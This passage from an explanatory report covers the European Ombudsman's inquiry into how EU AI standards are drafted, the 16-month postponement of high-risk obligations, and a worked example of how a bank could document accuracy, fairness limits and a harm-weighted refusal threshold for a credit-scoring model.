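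Those documents matter because the drafters decide more than technical details. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, they also have to make discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights. For instance, whether a provider must measure wrong refusals separately for each group is a question of fairness as well as statistics.

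Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, argues that large technology companies dominate the standards work. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts in a 2025 survey. It added that writing standards requires industry's technical knowledge, and that an association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for quality and risk management.

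It is hard to tell who is right, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and "independent" experts could include consultants with industry clients. Even a correct count would not measure influence, because companies can more easily pay people to attend meetings for several years. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part are obstacles for groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment.

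The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration and accepting that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to use its means to make standards bodies more open, and publicised that request two days later (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). These are suggestions, so the meetings on accuracy and robustness may well remain closed to the public.

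### Does postponement help?

In the recitals to the amending regulation, the European Union (2026) justifies the 16-month postponement for Annex III systems partly by arguing that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late. A bank that built its own approach in 2026, for example, might have had to redo part of it when the standards arrived.

The standards may not be ready in time. CEN plans to publish the logging draft a year after opening it for comment, and the quality-management standard took another three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, a robustness standard citable by December 2027 would have had to be open for comment by about September 2026, only a month after the new project began. CEN could go faster by reusing the joint draft, but providers might still have only weeks to apply the final text.

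Postponement also harms people affected by the systems. At the example bank, the system wrongly flags 950 good applicants a month, or 15,200 over 16 months. Compliance would have prevented only some of these mistakes, and nobody can say how many. The exemption for systems already in use adds to the problem by giving companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

Whether the extra time helps will depend largely on how providers use it, because some of the most useful evidence takes a year to collect. If the bank starts lending to a random sample of refused applicants in December 2026, it will know the first month's outcomes in December 2027, when the requirements take effect. If it waits for the robustness standard, it will have no such evidence by then.

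### What the bank can do now

The bank can already assemble most of the evidence an authority is likely to ask for, but the available guides leave the most important decisions to the bank.

| Evidence | Available guide | What the bank has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for building, releasing and changing the model | EN 18286 | Who has the authority to stop a release |
| A file of risks to applicants | prEN 18228 (draft) | How much harm is acceptable |
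| Accuracy overall and by group, with confidence intervals | AESIA's accuracy guide | Which metrics matter most, and the minimum for each |
| Results of fault injection and stress tests | AESIA's robustness guide | How far performance may fall |
| A map of feedback loops and a random sample of refused applicants | Mostly research papers | How many risky loans to make in order to learn |
| Logs and a monitoring plan | prEN 18229-1 (draft) | When to investigate and when to stop the system |

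Only the standard in the first row can give the bank a presumption of conformity, and only for its quality management. The drafts are still useful for organising the work, but the bank should record which version it used so it can check for changes later.

Suppose the bank decides that the system must not wrongly flag good applicants under 25 much more often than good applicants in general, for whom the rate is 10%. It could set the limit for young people at 11% or at 12.5%. About 760 young applicants a month would repay. Even if the system treated them like everyone else, chance would push their measured rate above 11% in about 18% of months, but above 12.5% in only about 1%. The stricter limit would therefore cause frequent false alarms unless the bank combined several months of data. In practice the measured rates would be even noisier, because the bank would have to estimate them from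 its random sample. The bank can use statistics to work out what each limit would involve, but not to decide how much unequal treatment is tolerable.

The value the bank places on harm to applicants matters even more. Counting only its own costs, it has a threshold of 9.1% and refuses the seasonal workers, whom the model wrongly puts at 12%. If the bank added an amount h for the harm to each wrongly refused applicant, the threshold would be

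(€500 + h) / (€5,500 + h)

This exceeds 12% when h is more than about €182. A bank that valued the harm of a wrong refusal at €200 would therefore approve all the seasonal workers and discover the model's mistake. If it chose €150 instead, it would refuse them all and not discover the mistake. The bank should record the amount it chose, its reasons and which groups of applicants a different amount would affect, so that an authority that disagrees can recalculate the threshold.
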